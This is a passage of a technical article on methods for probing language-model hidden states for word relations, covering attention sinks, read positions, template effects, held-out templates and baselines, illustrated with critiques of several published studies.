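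The large vector is closely connected to attention. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the size of the first token's hidden state correlates strongly with the attention that token receives from other tokens. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains why the first token gets so much attention. A token's attention weights must add up to 1, even if none of the earlier tokens is relevant. The first token is available to every later one, so the model can learn to put the unneeded weight there.

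If a sentence average includes the first token, it may be mostly one constant vector divided by the token count. Leaving that token out removes most of the problem. In models that add a special marker to the start of every input, the marker is the token to leave out.

This is also a reason to avoid templates that begin with a slot, such as "A and B are connected", in a decoder without a start marker. The first word, or its first piece, is then the first token of the input, and its hidden state may be nearly the same whatever the word is. A short prefix or an added start marker avoids this.

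### Removing the effect of token count

There are several ways to keep the token count out of the vector:

- Read a single token, such as the last token of the second word.
- Average only the tokens of the two words, first within each word and then across the two. Each word then has a weight of one half, however many tokens it has. Placing the two word vectors side by side also preserves their order.
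- Subtract the mean over all pairs from each template token before averaging. In a decoder, the vectors at "The" and "word" become zero, so it no longer matters what the average divides them by.
- Keep only words that are a single token, or balance the token counts across the relations.

Leaving out the template tokens probably makes little difference in an encoder, because attention has already mixed information from the template into the words' vectors. When Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy averaged only the tokens of the text under study and BERT's special first token, probe scores changed only slightly. But many of their texts were reviews, comments and news items much longer than the template, so the template tokens were already a small part of the average. The effect could be larger with a word pair.

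None of the first three remedies fully removes information about the token count. A split word still shifts later tokens to new positions, and its vectors may differ from those of unsplit words. A simple check is to train a classifier on the token counts alone. If it predicts the relation better than chance, the researcher should balance the counts or report how much better the probe performs than this classifier.

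Agarwal took a similar precaution by requiring each passage and its rewritten version to differ by no more than 25 tokens. That is 5% to 8% of a passage of 300 to 500 tokens, whereas one extra token adds 17% to a six-token template.

### Mask tokens

BERT and similar encoders learned to fill gaps marked by a special mask token. A template such as "A is the [gap] of B" puts this token where a word for the relation would go. The token's vector starts out the same for every pair and can draw on the whole sentence. *PromptORE* (2023) uses this vector to represent the relation between two people, places or organisations mentioned in a text, and groups similar relations without labels.

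For word pairs, Ushio and colleagues considered three read positions in RelBERT: the mask token, the mean of all tokens, and the mean of all tokens except the mask. A researcher can also combine positions. *Entity or Relation Embeddings?* (2023) compared classifiers that read the two names, the mask token, or all three. In one example, the two people were siblings. The classifier that read the names found no relation, and the one that read the mask token predicted a parent, but the combined classifier was correct. This example comes from a selection of errors that the combined model corrected, so it shows that the positions can complement each other but not how often they do.

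The wording of the template also affects the mask token. *PromptBERT* (2022), which uses templates to represent whole sentences, tried to correct for this. It runs the template without a sentence in it, keeps the position numbers that the tokens would otherwise have had, and subtracts the resulting mask vector:

$$r_i = h_i - \hat h_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the mask vector with sentence $i$ in the template, and $\hat h_i$ is the one from the empty template. *CoT-BERT* (2023) uses a variant that fills the template up to a fixed length with padding tokens.

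When *PromptBERT* represented a sentence by the model's 200 most probable words at the mask, the correction raised the score from 56.19 to 60.39 and removed irrelevant predictions such as "nothing" and "yes". When it used the mask vector itself, the correction lowered the score slightly, from 67.85 to 67.43. An empty template is an unusual input, so its vector may be a poor estimate of what the template adds when the slots are filled. For word pairs, the mean over many filled templates is a safer estimate.

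BERT's special first token, often written CLS, is another position to read, since in an encoder it can draw on the whole sentence. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy found that it generally did worse than the average of all tokens.

### When the read position moves away from the word

Ghosh and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, found that the position of a word in the prompt can greatly affect a probe at the final token. They studied concreteness, the degree to which a word refers to something people can perceive. For example, "chair" is more concrete than "justice". They prompted four decoders with 8 to 20 billion parameters for a rating from 1 to 5, ending the prompt with "what is the concreteness of the word X?" They then recorded the hidden state at the last token and trained a small neural network to predict human ratings from it.

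When the noun was the last word of the prompt, the predictions correlated with the human ratings at about 0.98. When several other tokens followed the noun, the correlation was about 0.80 ± 0.10. Ghosh and Jiang attribute the drop to recency, the tendency of decoders to prioritize the most recent text.

A simpler description is that the read position moved away from the noun. The last token in the first prompt is the question mark directly after the noun, while in the others it is several tokens further on. Later text cannot change a decoder's hidden state at the noun, so it cannot have removed information about concreteness from that state. The lower correlation shows only that the probe found less of this information at the later read position.

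Recency may explain why less information from the noun reaches the final token, but the comparison doesn't test this. A test would keep the text before the noun fixed, add neutral suffixes of increasing length, and read each prompt at both the noun and the final token. The suffixes can't change the score at the noun, so any decline at the final token measures how much is lost between the two positions. Without the reading at the noun, a researcher could easily mistake a change of read position for an effect of the template's wording.

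The figure of 0.98 also needs some caution, partly because Ghosh and Jiang chose the prompt with the highest correlation. Their 25,000 sentences also contain only 15,853 different nouns, and in the condition without a sentence, every prompt for the same noun is identical. If they divided the data by sentence rather than by noun, many of the test prompts also appeared in training. This overlap would raise the scores for both noun positions, so it probably doesn't explain the gap between them.

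With a sentence before the question, the correlation was only 0.82 to 0.92. Ghosh and Jiang expected this, because the human ratings are for words without context. But adding a sentence also makes nearly every prompt different, so the network can no longer rely on exact copies, which might partly explain the lower correlation.

### Reading from an unrelated continuation

Reading after the word can also work well. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, read a concept entirely from text that has nothing to do with it. Their aim was to get one vector for a concept such as "black hole", which is more than one token long. Their prompt tells the model to remember a concept, names it, and continues with "Fact: The capital of France is Paris." They then combine the hidden states at selected tokens of this last sentence:

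$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(h_t(C) - \mu_t)$$

$h_t(C)$ is the hidden state at token $t$ of the continuation when the concept is $C$, and $\mu_t$ is the mean of $h_t(C)$ over many concepts. The weights $\alpha_t$ are zero or positive and add up to 1. Subtracting $\mu_t$ removes what the sentence about Paris contributes to the hidden state regardless of the concept. The continuation has the same tokens for every concept, so a longer concept doesn't change the weights.

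To set the means and weights, Gong and colleagues used 300 words that are a single token in all five of their models. For each of these words, an existing method (J-lens) provides a reference direction, which is the direction in the hidden state that makes the model more inclined to say the word. They measured how well the centred hidden states at each token of the continuation lined up with the centred reference directions:

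$$\rho_t = \max\left(0,\ \text{average cosine at token } t\right), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\rho_t}{\sum_u \rho_u}$$

Tokens that line up better get more weight, and tokens with a negative average get none. The calibration fixes these values before any test. The calibration took 0.1 hours on an A100 graphics processor for a model with 27 billion parameters.

The method assumes that a concept adds the same direction $g_C$ to several tokens of the continuation, with varying strength. The combined vector is then $\kappa g_C + \eta_C$, where $\kappa$ is the average strength and $\eta_C$ is everything else. If the first part is longer than the second, the error in direction has a limit:

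$$\left\lVert \frac{v_C}{\lVert v_C\rVert} - \frac{g_C}{\lVert g_C\rVert} \right\rVert \le \frac{2\lVert \eta_C\rVert}{\kappa\lVert g_C\rVert}$$

For example, if $\eta_C$ is a tenth as long as $\kappa g_C$, the two directions differ by at most about 11 degrees. The formula can't show that the shared direction exists, so its existence has to be tested.

For the test, Gong and colleagues took 500 other single-token words and fed each one to the model in two pieces, such as "air" and "port". They computed the vector from the continuation and checked whether the closest of the 500 reference directions was the one for the intact word. These are the percentages of correct matches:

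| Model | Vector from the continuation | Reference direction of the first piece | Mean of both pieces' reference directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.0 | 55.6 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.0 | 29.0 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99.2 | 50.0 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 99.4 | 58.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.8 | 48.2 | 52.4 |

A word's identity can therefore be recovered almost perfectly from an unrelated sentence after it. This doesn't contradict the drop in the concreteness study, because telling 500 words apart is a different task from predicting a rating, and Gong and colleagues calibrated their method for the positions it reads. The test also omits the most obvious alternative, the hidden state at the last piece of the word itself, so it shows that reading from the continuation works but not that it works better than reading at the word.

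A harder test used 37 pairs of concepts that begin with the same token. Each model read a description of one concept that didn't name it and passed if its hidden state was closer to that concept's vector than to the other's. A pair counted as correct only if the model passed for both concepts. Qwen3.6 27B got 26 pairs right and Llama 3.3 70B got 25, so the vectors contain information about more than the first token, but they often fail to separate similar concepts.

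The vectors also affect the model's output, which a probe alone could not have shown. Gong and colleagues gave the models questions whose answers depend on an unnamed intermediate concept. They then replaced that concept's vector in the hidden states with the vector of another concept. The answer that fits the new concept appeared among the model's ten most likely tokens in 28% to 61% of trials, compared with 2% to 5% for random directions.

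The prompt includes an instruction to remember the concept, so less information about it may remain after an ordinary suffix. All the tests used single concepts. With a word pair in the same prompt, the vector from the continuation might identify both words without containing the relation between them. Separating the relation from the words' identities would require the same additive baseline as at any other read position.

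## A semantic relation probe from word list to result

Diera and Scherp presented their study of word relations at LREC, a conference on language resources, in May 2026. The study goes from a word list to probes on pooled hidden states, so it shows how the choices described so far work together. They also reversed the words in each pair and tested their probes on input without the training templates. Both tests are worth copying, but the results have more than one possible explanation.

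### From WordNet to 15,000 sentences

Diera and Scherp drew 1,000 pairs at random from WordNet for each of their four relations. They added 1,000 random pairs after checking that the two words in each pair had no relation in WordNet. They also made sure the hypernym and hyponym lists did not overlap.

Diera and Scherp put 80% of the pairs into a training set and 20% into a test set, which gave each relation 200 test pairs. No lemma (the dictionary form of a word, such as "walk" for "walked") occurs in both sets. Keeping the sets separate in this way usually means discarding pairs. Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015), in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, divided the words of five datasets at random into training words and test words. They had to discard about half of the pairs because those pairs contained one training word and one test word. Diera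 and Scherp report 15,000 sentences from 5,000 pairs in three templates, so they lost none. They don't explain how they avoided the loss, but dividing the words first and then drawing pairs within each group would avoid it.

They split the word pairs into training and test sets before putting them into the templates. If they had written all the sentences first and split those at random, "The word dog relates to animal" could have been in the training set and "Consider dog and animal together" in the test set. With an 80/20 split, about 96% of test sentences (1 − 0.2²) would have shared their word pair with at least one training sentence.

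The templates differ in all three parts, though two share an infix:

| Template | Prefix | Infix | Suffix | Tokens that can depend on both words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word A relates to B | The word | relates to | (none) | 1 of 6 |
| A and B are connected | (none) | and | are connected | 3 of 5 |
| Consider A and B together | Consider | and | together | 2 of 5 |

The last column follows from the causal mask, since GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia-70M are all decoders. It assumes one token per word. Filling either of the first two templates with a random pair produces a false claim that the words are related.

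### Accuracy by relation

At each layer, Diera and Scherp averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in a sentence. They standardised each dimension with the mean and standard deviation of the training sentences and fitted a logistic regression with five labels. They did the same for the outputs of each layer's attention and feed-forward parts, but the layer's full output generally gave the best results.

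The table shows the accuracy for each relation, first averaged over the layers and then at the best layer. Guessing would get 0.20.

| Relation | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 0.46 / 0.49 | 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.72 / 0.74 |
| Antonym | 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.68 / 0.73 | 0.91 / 0.98 |
| Hypernym | 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.66 / 0.75 |
| Hyponym | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.80 / 0.84 |
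| Random | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.68 | 0.86 / 0.93 |

The probes were tested on new words in the same templates used for training, so these figures don't measure how well the probes would do with other wording.

In Pythia and GPT-2, antonyms are easiest, followed by hyponyms, hypernyms and synonyms. Diera and Scherp describe the same order for Llama, but there synonyms have a higher average than hypernyms (0.72 against 0.66), and their peaks are practically equal.

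Antonyms may lead partly because the word list includes adjectives, which have no hypernyms in WordNet. Cao and colleagues used only nouns, and on the same Llama model their probe did worse on antonyms than on hypernyms, with F1 scores 0.15 and 0.25 above those of a control probe trained on random vectors. Their experiment differs in many other ways, so part of speech is only one possible explanation. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (2024), which used prompts instead of probes, also found that models handle antonyms best.

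The confidence intervals are probably too narrow. For synonyms in Llama, Diera and Scherp give a peak of 0.74 ± 0.03. That is about the interval that 600 independent sentences would produce (± 0.035), but the 600 test sentences contain only 200 pairs, each in three templates. If the probe gets a pair wrong in one template, it is likely to get it wrong in the others. If it always got a pair's three sentences all right or all wrong, the interval would be ± 0.06. Resampling whole pairs instead of sentences would give the right width.

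The evidence that relations are concentrated in the middle layers is also weak. Diera and Scherp summarise the depth of a relation by its centre of mass,

$$\text{CoM} = \frac{\sum_l l\,a_l}{\sum_l a_l}$$

where $a_l$ is the accuracy at layer $l$. They divide the result by the number of the last layer, so that it runs from 0 to 1. It was close to 0.5 for every relation and model. But a probe with the same accuracy at every layer also has a centre of mass of exactly 0.5. If accuracy rose steadily from 0.60 at the first of 32 layers to 0.80 at the last, the centre would move only to about 0.53. The small gaps between averages and peaks in the table suggest that accuracy was in fact fairly flat.

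The first layers have had little opportunity to combine the two words, so good accuracy there may come from information about each word separately. Diera and Scherp don't report a baseline that processes the words separately.

Diera and Scherp compared the probes with cosine similarity, using the words without the templates. In GPT-2 and Llama, the similarities were nearly the same whether two words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated. They conclude that cosine similarity hides relations that a probe can find. However, they don't mention centring the vectors, so a large shared offset may be why the similarities were so close.

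### Reversing the words

For the reversal test, Diera and Scherp took hypernym, hyponym and random pairs and swapped the two words. A reversed hypernym pair counts as correct if the probe calls it a hyponym pair, and the other way round. Random pairs keep their label. These are the accuracies at the best layer, before and after the swap:

| Pairs | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
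| Hypernym | 0.69 → 0.60 | 0.71 → 0.63 | 0.88 → 0.81 |
| Hyponym | 0.67 → 0.43 | 0.74 → 0.45 | 0.89 → 0.65 |
| Random | 0.67 → 0.64 | 0.75 → 0.71 | 0.91 → 0.91 |

In Llama, reversing the pairs lowered the score by 0.07 for hypernyms and 0.24 for hyponyms. Diera and Scherp infer that the models favour hypernymy and represent the two directions unevenly.

The swap also changes the correct answer, though, and grouping Llama's results by that answer gives a different picture:

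| Correct answer | Pairs in their original order | Pairs reversed from the other list |
|---|---|---|
| Hypernym | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Hyponym | 0.89 | 0.81 |

On this reading, the probe has more trouble with the answer "hypernym" when the pairs come from the other list. The same four numbers fit either description. Diera and Scherp also give "dog, animal" as an example of a hypernym pair when they introduce the data, but label "The word animal relates to dog" as hypernymy when they describe this test. A reader therefore can't be certain which word came first in the row that fell by 0.24.

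The asymmetry may come from the word lists rather than the model. Suppose the hypernym list was made by picking random words and looking up their hypernyms. Words with many hyponyms, such as "animal" or "plant", would then often appear as the general word. If the hyponym list was made by picking random words that have hyponyms, its general words would be less typical. A probe that had learned to recognise typical hypernyms would do poorly on reversed hyponym pairs. Training the probe on both orders of every pair would remove this difference between the lists. If the gap of 0.24 remained, the model would be a more likely cause.

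The reversal test rules out one simple explanation, that a hidden state shows only that two words are related and not which came first. If that were true, the probe would have to give both orders the same label. Any pair it got right in one order would be wrong in the other, so the two accuracies could add up to at most 1. In Llama they add up to 1.69 for hypernym pairs and 1.54 for hyponym pairs.

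This argument holds only if both accuracies come from the same layer. Diera and Scherp note that the best layer often differed between the two orders. A probe that labeled every related pair a hypernym pair at one layer and a hyponym pair at another could reach accuracies that sum to 2 without any information about order. Choosing one layer in advance would prevent this.

Cao and colleagues avoid the problem with a stricter score, which counts a pair as correct only if the same probe gets it right in both orders. For Llama's final layer, this score exceeded the random-vector control by 0.18 for hypernyms, 0.17 for hyponyms, and 0.07 for both directions of the part-whole relation.

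These scores are not directly comparable with Diera and Scherp's accuracies. Cao and colleagues took the two words from different natural sentences, so the model never processed them together. Their probe had to combine the vectors itself, with the score

$$z_r = e_w^{\top} W_r\, e_v$$

for relation $r$, where $e_w$ and $e_v$ are the two word vectors and $W_r$ is a matrix of learned weights. They also had seven labels. But anyone with a template experiment can use the same both-orders criterion at no extra cost.

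### Direction without a relation

A probe can pass by judging which word is more general, so even a perfect score in both orders would not show that the model represents a relation between these two particular words. Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg (2016), in *Hypernyms under Siege*, estimated how general each word is from the variety of its contexts, without training a classifier. In one dataset, ranking pairs by the difference between the two estimates separated hypernym pairs from synonym pairs with an average precision of 0.948 over the top 100.

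Keeping the training and test lemmas separate doesn't prevent this, as Levy and colleagues found with classifiers on static word vectors. In four of five datasets, a classifier that saw only the second word still came within 5 points of the best classifier.

They then tested the classifiers on false pairs, such as "banana, animal", which they made by recombining words from the correct pairs in the test set. Across all their settings, the classifiers accepted false pairs about 0.935 times as often as true ones.

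Levy and colleagues attribute this to linear classifiers, which score each word in a pair separately and sum the scores, without comparing the two words. When they added the similarity between the two words, the ratio fell from 0.935 to 0.618, but overall performance improved only slightly.

The hidden states of a template sentence can contain information that depends on both words together, so Llama's probes might reject pairs like "dog, vehicle" that the older classifiers accepted. This would be easy to test by recombining the words of correctly labelled hypernym pairs, putting the new pairs into the same templates, and counting how often the probe classifies them as "random". Diera and Scherp's random pairs are probably easier for the probe, since two words drawn at random seldom look like a specific word followed by its category.

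### The same probes on new input

Diera and Scherp also gave Llama's probes two kinds of input that had not occurred in training. One was a new template, "A occurs with B", and the other was the bare pair, "A B". These are the accuracies averaged over the relations:

| Input | Average over the layers | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| The three training templates | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| A occurs with B | 0.47 | 0.92 |
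| A B | 0.55 | 0.74 |

The average over the layers fell by 0.25 with the new template and by 0.17 with the bare pair. (The 0.72 is lower than the 0.79 one gets by averaging Llama's five relations in the earlier table, or 0.77 without the random pairs. Diera and Scherp don't explain the difference.)

The peak rose by 0.08 with the new template and fell by 0.10 with the bare pair, so the published numbers don't support the paper's description of the peaks as largely stable. The rise is also strange, because probes that do much worse at most layers should not do better at their best layer than they did on the sentences they were trained on.

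The rise may come from how the peaks were calculated. The 0.84 for the training templates is close to 0.85, the average of the five separate peaks in the earlier table, so it seems each relation could peak at a different layer.

With a shifted template, such an average can be high even if the probes are useless. Suppose the shift makes the layer 5 probe predict "antonym" for every sentence, the layer 9 probe predict "synonym", and three other probes each predict a different one of the remaining labels. Every relation then has a peak of 1.00 because one probe labels all of its pairs correctly, but none of the five probes does better than chance. A peak of 0.92 with an average of 0.47 could be a milder case of this.

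A safer measure is accuracy over all five relations at one layer, with that layer chosen using the training templates. Counting how often the probe gives each answer would also show whether a shift has biased it towards one label.

### Poor calibration or template-bound features

Diera and Scherp conclude that the relation signals mostly don't depend on the prompt. They think the probes lost accuracy because their readout was poorly calibrated for the new input, even though the features were still available. The same thing happened in the earlier one-number example, where an offset put both classes on the same side of the threshold.

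They standardised the new input with the mean of the training sentences, which would have left such an offset in place. Averaging over each sentence also makes a large offset likely. Llama's tokenizer normally adds a start marker, whose hidden state can be very large. If the average includes the marker, it has a sixth or a seventh of the weight in the training templates, a fifth in "A occurs with B" and a third in "A B". If this were the only cause, accuracy should have been lowest for "A B", but its average accuracy was higher than that of "A occurs with B", so the wording or some other difference must matter too.

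One such difference is that both new inputs begin with a slot, whereas only "A and B are connected" did in training. Word A therefore appeared without a space before it in only a third of the probes' training sentences.

Alternatively, the probes at most layers may have learned features tied to the three templates. For example, the hidden states for "are connected" might differ depending on whether the two words before it are related. A probe trained on the sentence average could rely on that difference, but "A occurs with B" and "A B" have no suffix where it could appear. In that case, recalibrating the probe would not help, although the model might still represent the relation in another way.

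Diera and Scherp's interventions on sparse features provide some further evidence. They used a sparse autoencoder to represent Llama's hidden states as 32,768 features and selected the 256 with the largest probe weights for each relation. In one test, they added a relation's features to random pairs and measured how many more pairs the probe assigned to that relation. In the other, they removed the features from related pairs and measured how many the probe stopped labeling correctly.

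| Input | Random pairs gained by the relation | Related pairs that lost the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| The three training templates | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| A occurs with B | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| A B | 0.70 | 0.53 |

The 0.70 for the bare pair is weak evidence for stable features. The probe is linear, so adding a given amount to a feature changes the probe's scores equally in any template. Unless the added amounts came from related pairs in the new format, the result doesn't show that the model activates these features by itself when it processes "dog animal".

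The last column is more informative, because a pair can lose its correct label only if it had one. With "A occurs with B", the probe must therefore have classified at least 56% of the related pairs correctly before the removal, when choosing among the four relations. Chance would be 25%. If Diera and Scherp measured all four relations at the same layer, some usable information remained at that layer after the change of template. This doesn't show what happened at the other layers, where most of the accuracy disappeared.

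Two measurements at every layer would settle the question. The first is to subtract the new input's own mean and reapply the old probe. The test set has equal numbers of all five labels, so the mean is not biased towards any label. The second is to put the training pairs into the new format, train a new probe on them and test it on the same test pairs.

| Old probe after centring | New probe | Most likely explanation |
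|---|---|---|
| Recovers to about 0.72 | About 0.72 | An offset had moved the items across the old thresholds |
| Stays low | About 0.72 | The information is there, but the old probe relied on features tied to its templates |
| Stays low | Also low | The averaged hidden states contain less information about the relation |

The first row would support Diera and Scherp's reading. A change in the scale of some dimensions would also count as poor calibration, so if centring fails, the researcher should try dividing by the new input's standard deviations before accepting the second row. The answer may differ between layers, with an offset at some and template-bound features at others, and averaging over 32 layers would hide this difference.

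## Testing whether the result depends on the template

A probe that works in one template may depend on that template's wording, and a researcher with only one template cannot tell. Diera and Scherp's probes for Llama 3.1 lost about a third of their average accuracy when the sentence changed to "A occurs with B". A researcher can measure such a loss and narrow down its cause by using several templates and a few baselines. Researchers who study social bias in language models ran into this problem early because they had picked templates that were supposed to have no effect.

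### Neutral-looking templates that disagree

In 2019, May and colleagues adapted a bias test for static word vectors to models such as BERT. The test uses cosines to check, for example, whether male names are closer to career words and female names to family words. May and colleagues put each word into a "semantically bleached" template such as "This is the ___", which should carry no information relevant to the bias, so that the sentence's vector would represent the word alone.

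In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) tested the assumption that bleached templates are neutral, using nine templates, eight of them from May and colleagues. If the templates are neutral, the same sets of words should show more bias in each of them. They drew 20 random samples of ten jobs from a list of stereotypically female professions and 20 from a list of stereotypically male ones. They then calculated bias scores for these samples in each template and correlated the scores between templates.

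Correlations between templates were very weak and sometimes negative when the vector came from BERT's special first token, notably for "The ___ is a person." Even "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there", which contain the same words, were slightly negatively correlated. The templates agreed better when the vector came from the target word itself. Delobelle and colleagues don't mention centring the vectors, so an offset may have distorted the cosines and caused part of the disagreement.

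They also compared the words that BERT predicts for the slot in each template with its predictions for "This is the ___". For gendered words, the divergence was 0.05 to 0.22 in seven of the other eight templates from May and colleagues, but 0.83 in "The ___ is a [gap]". The divergence was lower, at 0.72, even in a control template that was deliberately not neutral, "The ___ is a nurse with superior technical skills".

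Hypernyms give a similar picture. Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020), in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, asked BERT to complete "A robin is a ___" and "Robins are ___" for 576 words, choosing from nine categories such as bird and vehicle:

| Input | Singular | Plural |
|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 67.5% | 44.1% |
| Only the word and the gap | 30.6% | 39.8% |

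The singular sentence raised the score by 37 points over the bare word, while the plural sentence raised it by only 4. In the plural sentence, BERT's top choice for "cars" was "trees". BERT got 36.6% of the words right in both sentences, not much more than the 30% expected if the two results were independent (0.675 × 0.441).

Part of the singular template's advantage may come from memorization. For pairs that appear in Wikipedia as "X is a Y", BERT was right 78.3% of the time.

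Results for models newer than BERT can also depend on the template. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) compares two templates for five reward models, which rate answers to help train other models. On questions about utilitarian ethics, the models scored 0.417 to 0.585 when the template presented each item as the reply to a fixed yes/no question, and 0.693 to 0.787 when it used an instruction that suited the task. The low scores were therefore partly due to an awkward template.

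Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, combined 12 templates with 500 questions from each of several datasets. They calculated how much of the variation in each model's score for the correct answer came from the template and how much came from the question. The template contributed more in nine of the 11 models, and the two exceptions were the smallest versions of GPT-2.

An effect that is the same for every question cancels in comparisons within a template, so this is a less serious problem for a template experiment than it sounds. Liu and Chu compare only the two separate contributions and leave out the interaction, which would not cancel.

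### Held-out templates, then centring

The table below contains invented scores for four probes. Each probe chooses among five relations, so the chance score is 0.20. The column headings give the cause of the results. In a real experiment, the researcher would have to infer the cause from the scores.

| Invented scores | Robust | Shifted by an offset | Tied to its templates | Ignores the sentence |
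|---|---|---|---|---|
| New words, training templates | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| New words, held-out template | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| The same after centring each template | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| New probe trained in the held-out template | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Baseline that processes each word separately | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Baseline that gets only the template's identity | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
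| Shuffled labels | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The first check is to train the probe on some templates and test it on another. With six templates, the researcher trains on five, tests on the sixth, and repeats this until each template has been held out. The researcher then compares the result with the score for new words in the training templates (the first row), so that only the template changes. The scores of two of the imaginary probes fall from 0.80 to 0.45.

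A held-out template has to differ from the training templates in text that can affect the activations being read. If a decoder's activations are read at the second word, changing only the suffix doesn't test the result, because text after that word can't affect them. Near-copies such as "This is the ___" and "That is the ___" belong in the same split, either training or held-out.

A held-out template with a new word order is likely to be a harder test than one with a synonym. Liu and Chu found that reordering a template's tokens moved the hidden states further than replacing a token with a synonym. Among errors and rewordings in the prompt's text, typing errors moved the hidden states most and paraphrases least.

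If the held-out score stays near perfect, it may hide a loss. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, model two classes as clouds of points with the same normal distribution around different centres. The best possible probability of ranking an item of one class above an item of the other is then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $s$ is the distance between the centres, measured relative to the spread within each class, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A separation of 8 gives an AUC of 1.000, and a separation of 4 still gives 0.998. Only at 2 does the score drop noticeably, to 0.921. Hai and Li estimated separations of about 8 to 40 for probes on sentence pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". In such a case, the researcher should report the separation in each template along with the AUC.

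The second check, suggested above for Diera and Scherp's probes, is to subtract each template's own mean and repeat the test, then train a new probe in the held-out template if the score stays low. In the second column, subtracting the means raises the score from 0.45 to 0.76, which suggests an offset between templates. In the third column it barely helps, but a new probe scores 0.79, which suggests an interaction between template and words rather than lost information.

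### Splitting by word and by template together

A researcher who holds out only templates will test the probe on words it already knows, and one who holds out only words will test it in sentences it already knows. The main result should come from new words in a new template. With 5,000 pairs, six templates and an 80/20 split that loses no pairs, the 30,000 sentences divide as follows:

| | Five training templates | One held-out template |
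|---|---|---|
| 4,000 training pairs | 20,000 sentences, for training | 4,000 sentences |
| 1,000 test pairs with new words | 5,000 sentences | 1,000 sentences, for the main result |

The other two groups help separate the effect of new words from the effect of a new template. Suppose (again with invented scores) the probe gets 0.95 on its training sentences, 0.80 on new words in the old templates, 0.60 on old words in the new template, and 0.45 when both are new. New words lower the score by 0.15 and the new template lowers it by 0.35, whether or not the other changes too. Reporting only the 0.60 would leave out the drop caused by new words.

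Ravichander and colleagues trained a probe to decide whether one word is a hypernym of another, taking the vector for each word from a Wikipedia sentence. The probe was right 92.8% of the time when the hyponyms in the test were new but the hypernyms had occurred in training. When both were new, its accuracy fell to 58.5%, where chance is 50%.

A probe given only the hypernym scored 48.4%, so simply memorising typical hypernyms doesn't explain the 92.8%. But Ravichander and colleagues used a nonlinear probe, which could have learned to recognise members of each category. It might then classify a new bird as a bird without having learned anything about hypernymy that applies to an unfamiliar category. Testing with new words in both slots would reveal this shortcut, but a single-word baseline would not.

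### Baselines and shuffled labels

The probe in the last column of the table of imaginary probes transfers best to the new template, but it ignores the sentence. It relies on properties of the single words, such as how general they are, which stay much the same in every template. The baseline that processes each word separately reveals this because it also scores 0.78, but holding out templates cannot. The robust probe scores 0.27 above its baseline of 0.50, and single-word properties don't explain that difference. It may come from something else, such as how the model combines the two words.

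Outside word-pair experiments, the equivalent baseline is a classifier given only the text. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studied probes that try to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. On a common set of 400 prompts, a classifier given only the list of words in each prompt had an AUC of 0.993. Most of the words that distinguished the test prompts, such as "choice" and "choices", came from their multiple-choice format. A high probe score on these prompts is therefore weak evidence that the model represents being tested.

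The baseline that gets only the template's identity should score exactly at chance if every pair appears in every template. A higher score means that some relations are more common in some templates, perhaps because the researcher deleted ungrammatical sentences. The remedy is to restore the balance before interpreting any other score.

For the shuffled-label check, the researcher randomly shuffles the labels among the pairs, keeping each pair's new label the same in all its templates, and then trains and tests the probe on these labels. If the test set uses new words, the score should be close to chance. A higher score usually means that some pairs or words are in both the training and test sets by mistake.

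The test labels should be shuffled too. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of probes that detect malicious instructions, trained a probe on shuffled labels but tested it against the real ones. Its AUC was 0.492, which is what one would expect even if training examples had leaked into the test set, because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the real ones. In the same study, a baseline that used only metadata reached 1.000, so shuffled labels can't replace a baseline for superficial differences. *Excess Separability* (2026) requires both a shuffled-label test and the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences.

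One shuffle is not enough, because scores at chance vary. For a probe with two classes of $n_+$ and $n_-$ independent test items, Hai and Li give the variance of a chance-level AUC as

$$\sigma_0^2 = \frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\,n_+ n_-}$$

With 100 items in each class, the standard deviation of the AUC is 0.04, so an AUC of 0.55 could easily be chance. A word pair counts as one item even if it appears in several templates.

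The chance level can also depend on the format of the prompt. Noël re-examined a published score of 0.211 for the model Qwen2.5-0.5B. The score is the largest distance between the AUC and 0.5 at any layer. Directions built from shuffled labels averaged 0.148 with one prompt format and 0.206 with another, so the published score was 2.07 standard deviations above chance with the first format and 0.18 with the second. Picking the best layer raised the chance level well above zero with both formats.

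### When the format coincides with the label

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines whether Qwen3-14B represents deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning differently. (Abduction means finding the best explanation.) The study used 250 tasks of each kind, but each kind came from its own dataset, so the format and the label cannot be separated. At layer 32, a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

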